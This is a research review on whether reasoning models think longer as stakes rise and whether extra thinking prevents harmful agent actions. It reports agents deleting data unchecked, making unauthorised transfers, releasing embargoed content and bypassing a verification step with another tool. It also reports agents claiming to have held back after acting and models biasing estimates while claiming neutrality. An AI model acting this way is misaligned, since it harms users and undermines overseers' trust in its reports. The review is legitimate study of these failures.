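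In this formula, w_x is the weight of task x's consequences, T(x) is the level of computation assigned to it, and κ_T(x) is the price of that level. Suppose there are only two levels, cheap and premium, and write Δ_x for the marginal gain from moving task x to the premium level. Upgrading the task lowers the total by w_x · Δ_x. Every upgrade costs the same, so the budget fixes how many there can be, and the best choice is to upgrade the tasks with the largest positive

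priority = w_x · Δ_x

If all the weights are equal, this rule selects the tasks with the largest gains and minimises the average error.

Bugs from SWE-bench Lite show how the two factors combine. The highest-priority bug had the most serious consequence grade, 2, and half of the 16 AI systems fixed it. The premium systems always succeeded and the cheap ones always failed, so the bug's gain was 1 and its priority was 2. No system fixed any of the hardest bugs. One of these also had grade 2, but its gain was 0, so its priority was 0.

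Difficulty alone is a good enough guide when errors are about equally serious and harder tasks gain more from extra computation. He and colleagues found that harder problems did tend to gain more in a sample of 150 competition maths problems (a rank correlation of +0.26), and that ranking by difficulty did better than ranking by consequence. They then assigned stakes to the problems independently of difficulty. Difficulty was still the better guide when a high-stakes error counted ten times as much as a low-stakes one, but consequence was slightly better at thirty times.

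On SWE-bench Lite, difficulty and gain had a correlation of −0.78, because the premium systems also failed on the hardest bugs. Some of this correlation comes from the measurement, since difficulty and gain are both calculated from the results of the same 16 systems. After He and colleagues removed the 76 bugs that no system fixed, the correlation weakened to −0.49. The priority rule is hard to apply because it requires knowing the gain before the task is done. He and colleagues could not predict the gain reliably from the bug reports, so their routing experiments use predicted consequence alone.

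The rule is also simple only because every upgrade costs the same. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove that dividing deliberation time among several problems is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. The exponential model avoids this difficulty because each token helps less than the one before, so a scheduler can keep giving the next token to whichever task would save the most money with it.

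### What people do when the stakes rise

People are a useful comparison because experimenters can raise the stakes for them directly. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested 1,236 university students in Nairobi on problems that people often get wrong. In one, students estimated the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, and in another they chose which cards to turn over to test a rule. The Cognitive Reflection Test used questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The bonus for a correct answer was $1.30 in some sessions and $130 in others, which was more than the students' median monthly income.

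The larger bonus increased the time students spent on a question by 39%, or 72 seconds on average, but their accuracy hardly changed. They still got between 40% and 90% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Only the Cognitive Reflection Test showed a statistically significant improvement, of about 10 percentage points. Across the tasks, an extra minute on a question was associated with about one percentage point more accuracy. This is only a correlation, because students may have spent longer on questions that confused them.

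Enke and colleagues suggest that most of these problems require "the right way of looking at the problem", which extra effort doesn't easily provide. In the simple model, that means a high error floor. A hundredfold rise in C adds 4.6τ to the best thinking time, so an increase of 72 seconds implies that τ is about 16 seconds. Students already spent about three minutes on a question with the smaller bonus, which would have removed almost all the avoidable error. The model's prediction fits most of the tasks but not the Cognitive Reflection Test, on which students spent more than two and a half minutes with the smaller bonus and still improved when it rose.

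The students may also have stopped too soon. Enke and colleagues note that 72 seconds is a modest response to a hundredfold larger bonus. They suggest that the students may have found the effort unpleasant, felt overconfident, or doubted that more thought would help, but they can't tell these explanations apart with their data. The students' confidence in their answers barely changed with the size of the bonus.

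Before seeing the results, 68 researchers and students familiar with experimental economics predicted, on average, that moving from the small bonus to the large one would improve performance by about 25%. For every task, they predicted more improvement than Enke and colleagues found.

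## Do reasoning models think longer when more is at stake?

When Enke and colleagues offered students a hundredfold larger bonus, they spent 39% longer on each question. Two experiments that measured something similar in reasoning models had opposite results. In one, two commercial models thought somewhat longer about software bugs with worse consequences. In the other, nine of ten models thought less about a project when it was labeled high-stakes.

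### Grading the consequences of a bug

To compare thinking with stakes, He and colleagues graded the consequences of each of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite. Their main grades came from a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which read the bug report, the official fix and the names of the changed files. It graded each bug from 0 (such as a cosmetic error) to 2 (such as silent data corruption). It gave 60 bugs grade 0, 196 grade 1 and 44 grade 2.

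For comparison, the same model graded the bugs from the reports alone, and a simple program graded them by keywords. Three people, one of them an author of the paper, graded 75 of the bugs without seeing the fixes. All four sets of grades had at most a negligible correlation with difficulty. A sample of 75 bugs can reliably reveal only correlations stronger than about 0.23, so the human grades are weak evidence on their own, but the three larger samples gave the same result.

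The grades are rough. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two graders agree beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.50 between the main grades and the human majority. When He and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model to grade the bugs with the same instructions, kappa fell to 0.18. DeepSeek put 55% of the bugs in the most serious grade, compared with 15% for Qwen.

Software maintainers' behaviour gives some independent support. They sometimes backport a fix, which means copying it into older versions that people still use. They did this for 8.3% of the fixes for grade 0 bugs, 20.6% for grade 1 and 41.9% for grade 2. Part of this pattern arises because some projects backport far more than others. Within single projects, the contrast between grade 2 and the rest was weaker and not statistically significant.

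### Thinking length on 300 bugs

He and colleagues then compared the length of five models' thinking on these bugs with the bugs' consequence grades. They used all 300 bugs for two of the models and a sample of 171 for the other three. The fifth column compares the most serious grade with the least serious.

| Model | Bugs | Token limit | Correlation of thinking length with consequence | Extra thinking for serious bugs | Bugs on which it hit the limit |
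|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 300 | 4,096 | +0.002 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | 16,000 | +0.203 | 20.5% | – |
| o4-mini | 171 | 12,000 | +0.239 | 31.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 171 | 24,000 | – | – | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 300 | 8,192 | – | – | 99.3% |

The results for the last two models show little about stakes. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking hit its limit on 298 of the 300 bugs, so the length of its thinking could hardly vary. DeepSeek-R1 hit a limit of 8,192 tokens on 92% of the bugs and a limit of 24,000 on more than half. On the bugs where it finished thinking, the relationship between thinking length and consequence was weak and not statistically significant, but those bugs exclude the ones it thought about longest.

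The length of Qwen3-8B's thinking varied from bug to bug but was unrelated to how serious the consequences were. The 4,096-token limit may also have affected the result, because it is less than the average output Wang, Yang and colleagues recorded for the same model on MATH500 with thinking on.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini thought longer about the more serious bugs, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. But the relationship is weak. The rank correlations are 0.2 to 0.24, so the consequence grade accounts for only 4–6% of the variation in how the bugs rank by thinking length. With a sample of 171, the true correlation could be about 0.15 higher or lower. Errors in the grades tend to push a correlation towards zero, so the two models may track stakes more closely than we can see from these correlations.

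It isn't clear that the models were responding to stakes. Repair difficulty probably doesn't explain the pattern, since it is almost unrelated to consequence in these bugs. But serious bugs may differ from cosmetic ones in other ways that lengthen thinking. For example, a fault in a database migration may involve more code than a misspelled message. He and colleagues also don't compare thinking length with difficulty, so their audit can't show whether it follows difficulty more closely than stakes.

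They describe the response of these two models as "weak but inadequate". Whether it is inadequate depends on how much more the models should think. In the simple model of the previous section, the right amount of thinking for the hard puzzle was 4,600 tokens, and each tenfold rise in the stakes added 2,300, or 50%. By that measure, 20–31% more thinking is right if a serious bug is about two and a half to four times as bad as a cosmetic one. Corrupted data is usually far more than four times as bad as a cosmetic bug. If it were a thousand times as bad, the right increase would be 150%.

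But the yardstick assumes that more thinking reduces errors, and larger thinking budgets did not consistently improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on a sample of these bugs. So even if the small increases in thinking fall short of the yardstick, the shortfall may cause almost no extra errors.

All five models date from 2025, before Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked with a manually set thinking budget. Newer models that decide when to think may behave differently. The grades also apply to whole bug reports, so the audit can't show whether a model thinks longer at the one dangerous step in an otherwise ordinary task.

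### The same choice at different stakes

Comparing serious bugs with cosmetic ones changes the task as well as the stakes. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and changed only the stakes. They had 21 language models each play a manager who assigns special projects either to an employee or to an AI system.

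For each project, the manager sees the gap in expected accuracy between the employee and the AI, from −35 to +35 points, and how much more or less the employee would enjoy the project than their usual work, from −100 to +100. These two numbers give 315 combinations, each shown with a low, medium or high stakes label. In the instructions, a high-stakes project is one that is very important for the organisation. Collins and colleagues ran every model 40 times on every combination.

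They summarised the choices with an exchange rate, which is the number of enjoyment points needed to offset one point of accuracy. For 600 people who did the same task, the rate was 2.96 at low stakes and 6.11 at high stakes. Suppose that an employee would enjoy a project 60 points more than usual but is 15 points less accurate than the AI. At the low-stakes rate, the accuracy gap is worth 44 enjoyment points, so the employee gets the project. At the high-stakes rate it is worth 92, so the AI does. (This leaves aside any general preference for one kind of worker.)

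All 21 models also gave accuracy more weight as the stakes rose, and 20 of them changed more than people did. At high stakes, 11 models had an exchange rate above 20, high enough for accuracy to decide any conflict in the experiment. Five of the models never chose the less accurate worker for the sake of enjoyment at high stakes.

Collins and colleagues could count the reasoning tokens of ten models. Nine used fewer tokens at high stakes than at low stakes on the same projects, and Gemini 4 used more. All ten used more tokens when accuracy and enjoyment favoured different workers than when they favoured the same one.

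Most of the models thought less when the decision mattered more, but high stakes may also have made the decision easier. At low stakes, a manager has to weigh accuracy against enjoyment, whereas at high stakes, a manager who cares only about accuracy just has to check which worker is better. On this explanation, thinking length still followed difficulty (how closely balanced the two options were), and the stakes affected it only by changing that balance.

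Two results fit this explanation. The models' choices moved towards accuracy at high stakes, and conflicts between the two criteria took more tokens. A third result fits less well, because all ten models still used more tokens on conflicts when the stakes were high. If accuracy alone had settled those decisions, conflicts should not have taken extra tokens. Some models may still have been weighing enjoyment, and a model that ends up ignoring enjoyment may need a few sentences to decide to do so.

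Collins and colleagues didn't test whether models use fewer tokens at high stakes because the choice gets easier, but data like theirs could. If this explanation is right, the drop in tokens should come mostly from projects where the criteria conflict, because the other projects are easy at any stakes. The drop should also be largest for the models whose choices moved furthest towards accuracy. If tokens fell just as much on projects where the same worker was both more accurate and happier to do the work, an easier choice couldn't be the reason.

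If the explanation is right, thinking less was also reasonable, because a manager who has settled on accuracy has little left to think about. The experiment therefore can't show that models neglect stakes, only that a high-stakes label doesn't by itself make most of these models think longer.

Collins and colleagues did not plan their analysis of token counts in advance. With 315 matched pairs, a small but consistent difference can be statistically significant. The prompt also invited the models to think briefly in their visible answers, and the reasoning-token counts may exclude that text. But the 21 models include recent ones, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so this evidence is more current than the audit.

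Neither experiment closely resembles an agent about to delete a database. The manager's choices have no correct answer and no irreversible result, and the bug-repair experiment does not separate the effect of stakes from other differences between bugs. A more direct test would give an agent the same deletion command for a disposable test database and for a live one with customer records, then count its thinking tokens just before it runs the command. The command would be equally easy in both settings, so a difference in thinking length would be much stronger evidence that the model responds to stakes.

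### Praising caution

A prompt can lengthen reasoning without changing the task or the stakes. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B short calculations with exact answers, such as finding the day of the week for a date. One version of the prompt praised caution and rewarded the model for expressing doubt when it was uncertain. The other praised competence and rewarded confident, concise answers. The researchers ran each version 24 times at medium reasoning effort and 24 times at high.

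Praising caution made the hidden reasoning about 546 characters longer (probably 100 to 200 tokens) at both effort levels. At high effort, the model got 19 of 24 answers right with the cautious prompt and 16 with the confident one. At medium effort, it got 15 right with either. Differences this small could easily be chance. Confident wrong answers fell from eight to four, but those are also small numbers.

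The experiment had no neutral prompt, so we can't tell whether caution lengthened the reasoning or the request for concise answers shortened it. Other wording changes had similar or larger effects. In a separate test, telling the model that somebody would review its reasoning, instead of asking for a brief final answer, added 1,100 to 1,300 characters. Exam-style wording on another set of calculations added about 300 to 360 characters, and the extra length on a task was only weakly related to any gain in accuracy.

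None of these prompts changed how serious the consequences of a mistake would be, so the study provides no direct evidence about stakes. It does suggest that stakes could affect thinking indirectly, because a developer who knows that a step is dangerous could word the prompt more cautiously, and the model might then reason for longer. But the model would be responding to the wording, so this would not happen if the developer mistook a dangerous step for a routine one.

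### Whether models register the stakes

A model can't adjust its thinking to the stakes unless it can recognise them. Several results suggest that language models can, at least roughly. He and colleagues found that two models rated the same bugs as more severe when the software mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working from the bug reports alone, graded 23 of the 44 serious (grade 2) bugs correctly and the other 21 as grade 1, so it never mistook a serious bug for a cosmetic one.

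In these cases, the researchers asked the models about severity directly. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for the same information inside a model that had not been asked about it. As a language model processes text, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent what it has read. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from these activations.

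McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, a model without a thinking phase. GPT-4o wrote the training texts, which described high-stakes and low-stakes situations. The researchers defined an interaction as high-stakes if the model's output or actions could have substantial real-world consequences, as with medical or investment advice. They removed examples that a classifier could sort just by spotting words like "trivial".

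They then tested the probes on texts from other sources, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and requests to use tools. On the development data, the best type of probe scored a random high-stakes text higher than a random low-stakes one more than 95% of the time, on average. On the final test data, the probes did about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that the researchers had trained or prompted for the task. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation because they reused activations that the model being probed had already produced.

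The signal is less useful when false alarms must be rare. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. The tests were also easier than real use in some respects. GPT-4o labeled the texts, the researchers discarded those whose stakes it rated ambiguous, and half of the texts in each test set were high-stakes.

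A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about stakes, but the model may not use that information to produce its output. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They averaged its activations over 50 high-stakes prompts, such as questions about leaving an abusive partner, and subtracted the average over 50 low-stakes prompts. They added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it answered low-stakes questions, and subtracted it while it answered high-stakes ones.

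Adding the vector made the answers more cautious, with words such as "carefully", and subtracting it made them more direct. Larger changes to the activations had larger effects. But most of the evidence consists of examples, and some suggest that the vector represented more than stakes. When asked whether to take a walk or stretch, the model with the added vector advised the user to think about their finances before buying a laptop. The high-stakes prompts all concerned major life decisions, including investments and quitting a job, so the vector may also have represented those topics.

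In the same paper, Cahyono and Subramanian also ranked scenarios from clear crises to more finely balanced dilemmas. The models asked the user more questions as the scenarios became less clear (rank correlation 0.747). This is a sensible way to give advice, but it suggests that the models' caution can depend on how hard the decision is even when the stakes are consistently high.

Neither the probe study nor the steering study measured thinking length, and neither used a model with a thinking phase. They make it plausible that a reasoning model represents the stakes of a request in its activations, but they don't show whether that representation affects how long the model thinks. Researchers could test this by adding a stakes vector to a reasoning model's activations and counting the tokens it writes before it answers.

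### Abstaining when errors cost more

Thinking longer is one way to respond to high stakes, and abstaining is another. The right rule for abstaining is easy to derive when the cost of an error is explicit, so it offers a cleaner test of whether models act on costs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, an incorrect answer would lose λ points and abstaining would earn 0. If a model has probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is

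c − λ · (1 − c)

This is at least zero, and answering is therefore worthwhile, when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer if it is at least 50% sure. That threshold rises to about 91% with a penalty of 10 points and about 99% with a penalty of 100.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100 on grade-school maths, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right.

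The next table shows results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The third column gives the share of decisions to answer or abstain that matched the rule, given the model's stated confidence. Wang and colleagues scaled the scores so that always abstaining earns 0 and answering every question wrongly earns close to −1. The last column gives the score the model would have earned by following the rule.

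| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched the rule | Score | Score under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | 40.3% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% | 25.6% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 76.1% | 11.9% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 93.5% | 49.2% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

All ten models scored below zero at these penalties, so a model that refused to answer anything would have beaten every one of them.

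The models were overconfident, and they also failed to abstain when their stated confidence was too low to justify answering. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's stated confidence was usually low enough that it should have abstained, so following the abstention rule would have removed almost all of its loss. Qwen3-Next-Thinking's stated confidence averaged 93.5% although it got most answers wrong, so following the rule would have removed only about half of its loss. Accounting correctly for the penalty for errors helps much less when a model badly misjudges how likely it is to be right.

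The prompt may explain some of the refusal to abstain, since it asked for the model's "best answer" while also offering the option to abstain. But when Wang and colleagues told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, it made almost no difference. The penalties were also only points in a test, and a model might respond differently to the prospect of real harm.

In other conditions, models can use their confidence to decide whether to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, on 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. They first measured each model's confidence in its answers, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. Changing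 Gemma's activations to raise its confidence made it abstain less often, and changing them to lower its confidence made it abstain more often.

In a final test, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. When the researchers varied the threshold, the models adjusted their abstention accordingly. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who gave the models only the penalty and left them to work out how confident they needed to be.

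The difference suggests that the models may fail to turn a penalty into a confidence threshold, and do better when given the threshold. Other differences between the experiments could also explain the results. Kumaran and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and three of their four models could give only a very short answer, with no reasoning first. They also excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. Testing the same models on the same questions, once with a penalty and once with the equivalent threshold, would separate these explanations.

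If a missing conversion is the problem, it may also affect thinking length. A model told that a mistake would have serious consequences would have to infer that it should think longer, whereas a prompt such as "Please think hard before responding." is a direct instruction to do so.

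## Does more thinking prevent harmful actions?

Suppose a developer adds "Please think hard before responding." just before an agent deletes the wrong database table. If something in the agent's context shows that the table is the wrong one, the extra thinking may prevent the mistake. If nothing does, the mistake is part of the simple model's error floor f, which thinking can't lower.

Several studies have changed a model's effort level, or switched its thinking on and off, and measured how often it did something it shouldn't have. None raised effort only at an irreversible step. Some measured harmful answers or needless edits to code, so they provide only indirect evidence about the deletion.

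### Harm spread across a long context

More thinking helped most in a test where no single passage revealed the harm. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split 100 harmful requests into fragments and scattered the fragments through text from books. A neutral instruction at the end asked the model to describe the complete procedure. The researchers counted a response as safe unless another language model judged that it fully carried out the original request.

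The table gives the share of safe responses from GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, at three effort levels.

| Surrounding text | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

The second row is more relevant here because an agent's context is usually long, since it carries the results of earlier steps. Effort made a large difference, but even at high effort the model wrote out the harmful procedure in more than a third of cases.

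Fu and colleagues also sorted the smaller GPT-oss-20b's unsafe responses by what had gone wrong in the reasoning when the fragments were in 16,000 tokens of text. In some, the model assembled the fragments without recognising that the result was harmful. In others, it gave a warning and then complied.

| Effort | Average reasoning | Safe | Didn't recognise the harm | Warned but complied | Complied, out of cases where it recognised the harm |
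|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% | 74% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% | 23% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% | 12% |

The last column can be calculated from the others if we assume that the model recognised the harm in every safe response. This assumption is only roughly true, because incomplete answers also count as safe.

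At low effort, the model wrote about 300 characters of reasoning, which leaves little room to put the fragments together and consider what they add up to. At high effort, it noticed the danger about three times as often. When it noticed, it still complied 74% of the time at low effort and 12% at high effort. The share of all responses that warned and then complied only halved, because the model noticed the danger in many more responses at high effort. That share therefore understates how much thinking helped once the model had noticed the danger.

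Both changes mattered. If the model had only become better at recognising harm, and had still complied in 74% of the cases it recognised, about 77% of its responses would have been unsafe. If it had only become better at acting on what it recognised, about 76% would have been unsafe. With both improvements, 23% were unsafe.

Models learn in training to refuse malicious requests like these. Fu and colleagues note that effort may affect whether a model applies its safety policy, as well as how well it understands the request. A request to clean up a test database does not violate that policy, so an agent working on the wrong database has to recognize the mistake from facts available to it.

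### Checking, and thinking about checking

According to the PocketOS agent's later account, it had not checked what its deletion would affect. If that account is right, longer reasoning would have helped only by leading the agent to look something up. That is plausible, since Sun and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 took more verification steps at higher effort.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, examined how the work itself changes with effort level. They ran Kimi K3, whose reasoning is fully visible, at four effort levels on the same software, customer-service and general tool-use tasks. They sorted each turn into eight kinds of work, such as retrieving information, verifying a result, and deriving a conclusion from information already available, and classified the reasoning separately from the visible replies and tool calls.

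As effort rose, the model devoted a smaller or nearly unchanged share of its reasoning to deriving conclusions and a larger share to dealing with its environment. The largest increase was in verifying on bug fixes, in retrieving on customer-service tasks, and in interpreting tool output on the two other benchmarks. This is encouraging for dangerous steps, because an agent needs to retrieve and verify information before deleting anything.

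However, the mix of visible actions changed comparatively little, so the shift was mainly in what the model reasoned about. On bug fixes, the model took more steps, so even an unchanged mix would include more checks. On the customer-service tasks, it reasoned for longer but took roughly the same actions in about the same number of turns. These tasks are the closest of the four benchmarks to the deletion because the agent alters bookings and orders. The extra reasoning could help the agent use the facts it already had, but it brought in few new ones because the number of lookups stayed about the same.

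Kimi K3 solved 69.7% of tasks at low effort and 78.4% at high effort, but maximum effort brought no measurable further improvement. Zeng and colleagues measured success and wasted tokens, not damage, so they counted a harmful error the same as any other failure.

Their definition of waste would need an exception for dangerous steps. It includes repeated tool calls that fetch unchanged information, and they suggest that developers could use their labels to train more efficient models. Checking the database one last time before a deletion will usually return what the agent has already seen, so a model trained on these labels might learn to skip that check.

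### Edits that nobody needed

The clearest evidence against relying on reasoning effort comes from a task where the right action is to do nothing. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 200 real bug reports whose official fixes had already been applied. An agent should notice that the bug is gone and leave the code alone, except perhaps for tests and documentation. Across five models, agents made unnecessary changes in 35–65% of cases.

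Editing the code is easy for these models. As with the deletion, the hard part is deciding whether to do it. The stakes are much lower, though, since an unnecessary edit mostly makes software harder to maintain.

Gloaguen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini at four effort levels with only the bug report as its prompt. It correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. The rise is only 4.3 points, and each figure is uncertain by about 7 points. In the paper's main results, the same model with the same prompt scored 60.5% at extra high effort, so two runs at what appears to be the same setting differed by 5.3 points, more than the difference between low and extra high effort.

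The result doesn't rule out an effect of effort. The researchers tested for a trend across the four effort levels, but with so few levels, even a perfectly steady rise gives a p-value of 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The data are also compatible with an improvement of 10 points, though that would be much smaller than the improvement from changing the prompt. The next table gives the share of cases in which two agents correctly left the code alone.

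| Prompt | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the code to fix the issue | 36.5% | 56.5% |
| Bug report only | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| Reproduce the bug, then address it | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or abstain | 88.5% | 80.5% |

In the third row, telling the agent to check first did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini do worse. The large improvement came only when the prompt also said that the agent could abstain. If higher effort makes agents verify more, as it did for Kimi K3 on bug fixes, the extra checks may do little good unless the agent treats doing nothing as acceptable.

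Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this "action bias" mainly to training, in which most tasks require a change to the code. They conclude that the models need to be told that they can abstain, and that more thinking won't substitute for that instruction.

The better prompt didn't reduce success on ordinary, unfixed bugs. But it made GPT-5.4 mini more willing to leave code alone without making it better at telling a real fix from a bad one. On 150 tasks where the researchers had applied a faulty fix from a weaker model, the model wrongly left the code alone in 77.3% of cases with only the bug report and in 93.6% with the better prompt.

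That may be a good tradeoff for a deletion, because an unnecessary request for confirmation takes a minute of the user's time, while the user may lose the database if the agent skips a necessary one.

### When thinking raises the risk

Some experiments found that thinking made behaviour less safe. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 1,128 harmful queries to a range of reasoning models and compared the Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. In mid-sized models, thinking lowered the risk of the answers, made harmful instructions less usable and led to more refusals. It raised the risk in both the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and the largest, with 235 billion.

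The researchers suggest that the largest model had become too ready to help. In its reasoning, it often reframed a harmful query as a reasonable theoretical or experimental question and then answered it. This would be worrying if it held for larger models in general, but the evidence is thin. The reversal at each end rests on one model, and the study tested no models between 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. The largest model may also have been trained differently. Like the study by Fu and colleagues, this one measured answers to malicious queries, and it only compared thinking turned on with thinking turned off.

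In these studies, the environment stayed still while the model reasoned. For *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a simulated city where pedestrians and vehicles kept moving during the model's reasoning. Eight models that can process images, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, guided an agent along its streets. The simulator counted collisions that happened while the agent was acting separately from those that happened while the model was still deciding. Both counts are averages per trip over 36 routes with dense traffic.

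| | Default effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions while acting | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Collisions while deciding | 34.3 | 56.1 |
| All collisions | 40.7 | 62.0 |
| Trips that reached the destination | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Trips completed without any safety incident | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The extra collisions came from delay. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 took 5.8 seconds to respond at medium effort and 51.9 seconds at higher effort, but the distance it covered per decision rose only from 1.69 to 1.88 metres. This is the harm from delay in the simple model.

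An agent about to delete a database table can nearly always wait, so the first row matters most for that case. Collisions while acting fell by about 8%, which suggests that the decisions themselves improved slightly. The improvement might have been larger if the world had paused while the model thought, because at higher effort the model acted on older information about the street. Xu and colleagues compared a paused world with a moving one, but only at default effort.

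### Harm the model never considers

These results disagree partly because agents arrive at harmful actions in different ways. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected such failures in *AgentAbstain* by running 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks they built in simulated environments with working tools. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other task differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or a record that contradicts the request, and there the agent should refuse or ask.

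Agents in Liu and colleagues' study were no more careful when their actions would change something. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of tasks that required an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that required only a report. The researchers ran each task once per model and don't report results by effort level, so their study doesn't show which failures more thinking would prevent.

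Agents sometimes fail by acting before they consider what could go wrong. Seven models left a traveller with no reservation by cancelling a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 in a task designed to make them stop, and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

More thinking is likely to help here if it comes before the irreversible step. The flight instructions contradicted each other from the start, so an agent that worked through the whole request before its first tool call could have found the problem. The GPT-oss-20b experiment supports this, since the facts that the model connected more often at higher effort were already in its context.

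Extra thinking is hard to time, however. An agent that hasn't considered the danger has no reason to think longer, so letting the model choose its own thinking length works worst in these cases. A fixed minimum amount of thinking before every irreversible action wouldn't depend on the agent suspecting danger. If the agent needs a fact that isn't in its context, as may have happened at PocketOS, it also has to look it up.

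### Recognising the danger and acting anyway

In some *AgentAbstain* tasks, the problem appears only during the work, for example when a tool returns conflicting evidence. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent went ahead after a tool result had shown it the warning sign.

Some of those agents may have overlooked the warning they received, but others showed more clearly that they had recognised it. GPT-5.4 repeated a label that marked a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required verification tool was missing, then made an unauthorised $500 transfer. In 2.6% of all the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took the action or delivered the result but claimed to have held back. Gloaguen and colleagues found that their coding agents also sometimes edited the code after establishing that the bug was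 already fixed.

The evidence on whether more thinking prevents harmful actions is mixed. When GPT-oss-20b recognised a harmful request, it complied much less often at higher effort, but GPT-5.4 mini made unnecessary edits almost as often. One possible explanation is that training gave GPT-oss-20b a rule for harmful requests, and extra thinking helped it reach and apply that rule. Training may have mostly rewarded GPT-5.4 mini for producing patches, leaving it without a rule for bugs that were already fixed, so it still produced a patch after thinking longer.

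Gloaguen and colleagues could test this explanation with their own benchmark. They varied effort only with the plain bug report, not with the prompt that says abstaining is allowed. If the explanation is right, effort should make a larger difference with that prompt, because it gives the model a rule to apply. If effort still makes no difference, the remaining errors are probably part of the floor.

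When an agent has already identified that the verification tool is missing, an external safeguard is more dependable than further reasoning. A payment system that blocks unverified transfers would have stopped the $500 transfer regardless of the agent's reasoning.

### Reasoning that justifies the act

In a third kind of failure, the model reasons its way to an action that it should have rejected. The Qwen3 model that reframed harmful queries as theoretical questions is one example. In *AgentAbstain*, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required verification step by using a different tool, though Liu and colleagues don't establish why.

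Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, show the process in a harmless setting. They asked models for estimates of obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause if it fell on the other. The prompt asked for the most accurate estimate possible, so the donation should have made no difference. The researchers set the threshold at the model's own median estimate without the bet, which means that an unbiased model would land on the favoured side about half the time. They measured

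bias = 2 · (p − 0.5)

where p is the share of estimates on the side that benefits the good cause. The bias is 0 for a model that ignores the donation and 1 for a model that always lands on the good side. It was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.16 for GPT-5.6.

In one run at high reasoning effort, the good cause would benefit from an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million spots, then revised its assumptions about the giraffes several times, lowering the estimate to 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, where it stopped. It wrote repeatedly as it did this that it was ignoring the bet and giving its honest estimate. Here the model used the extra thinking to reach the answer that suited the good cause.

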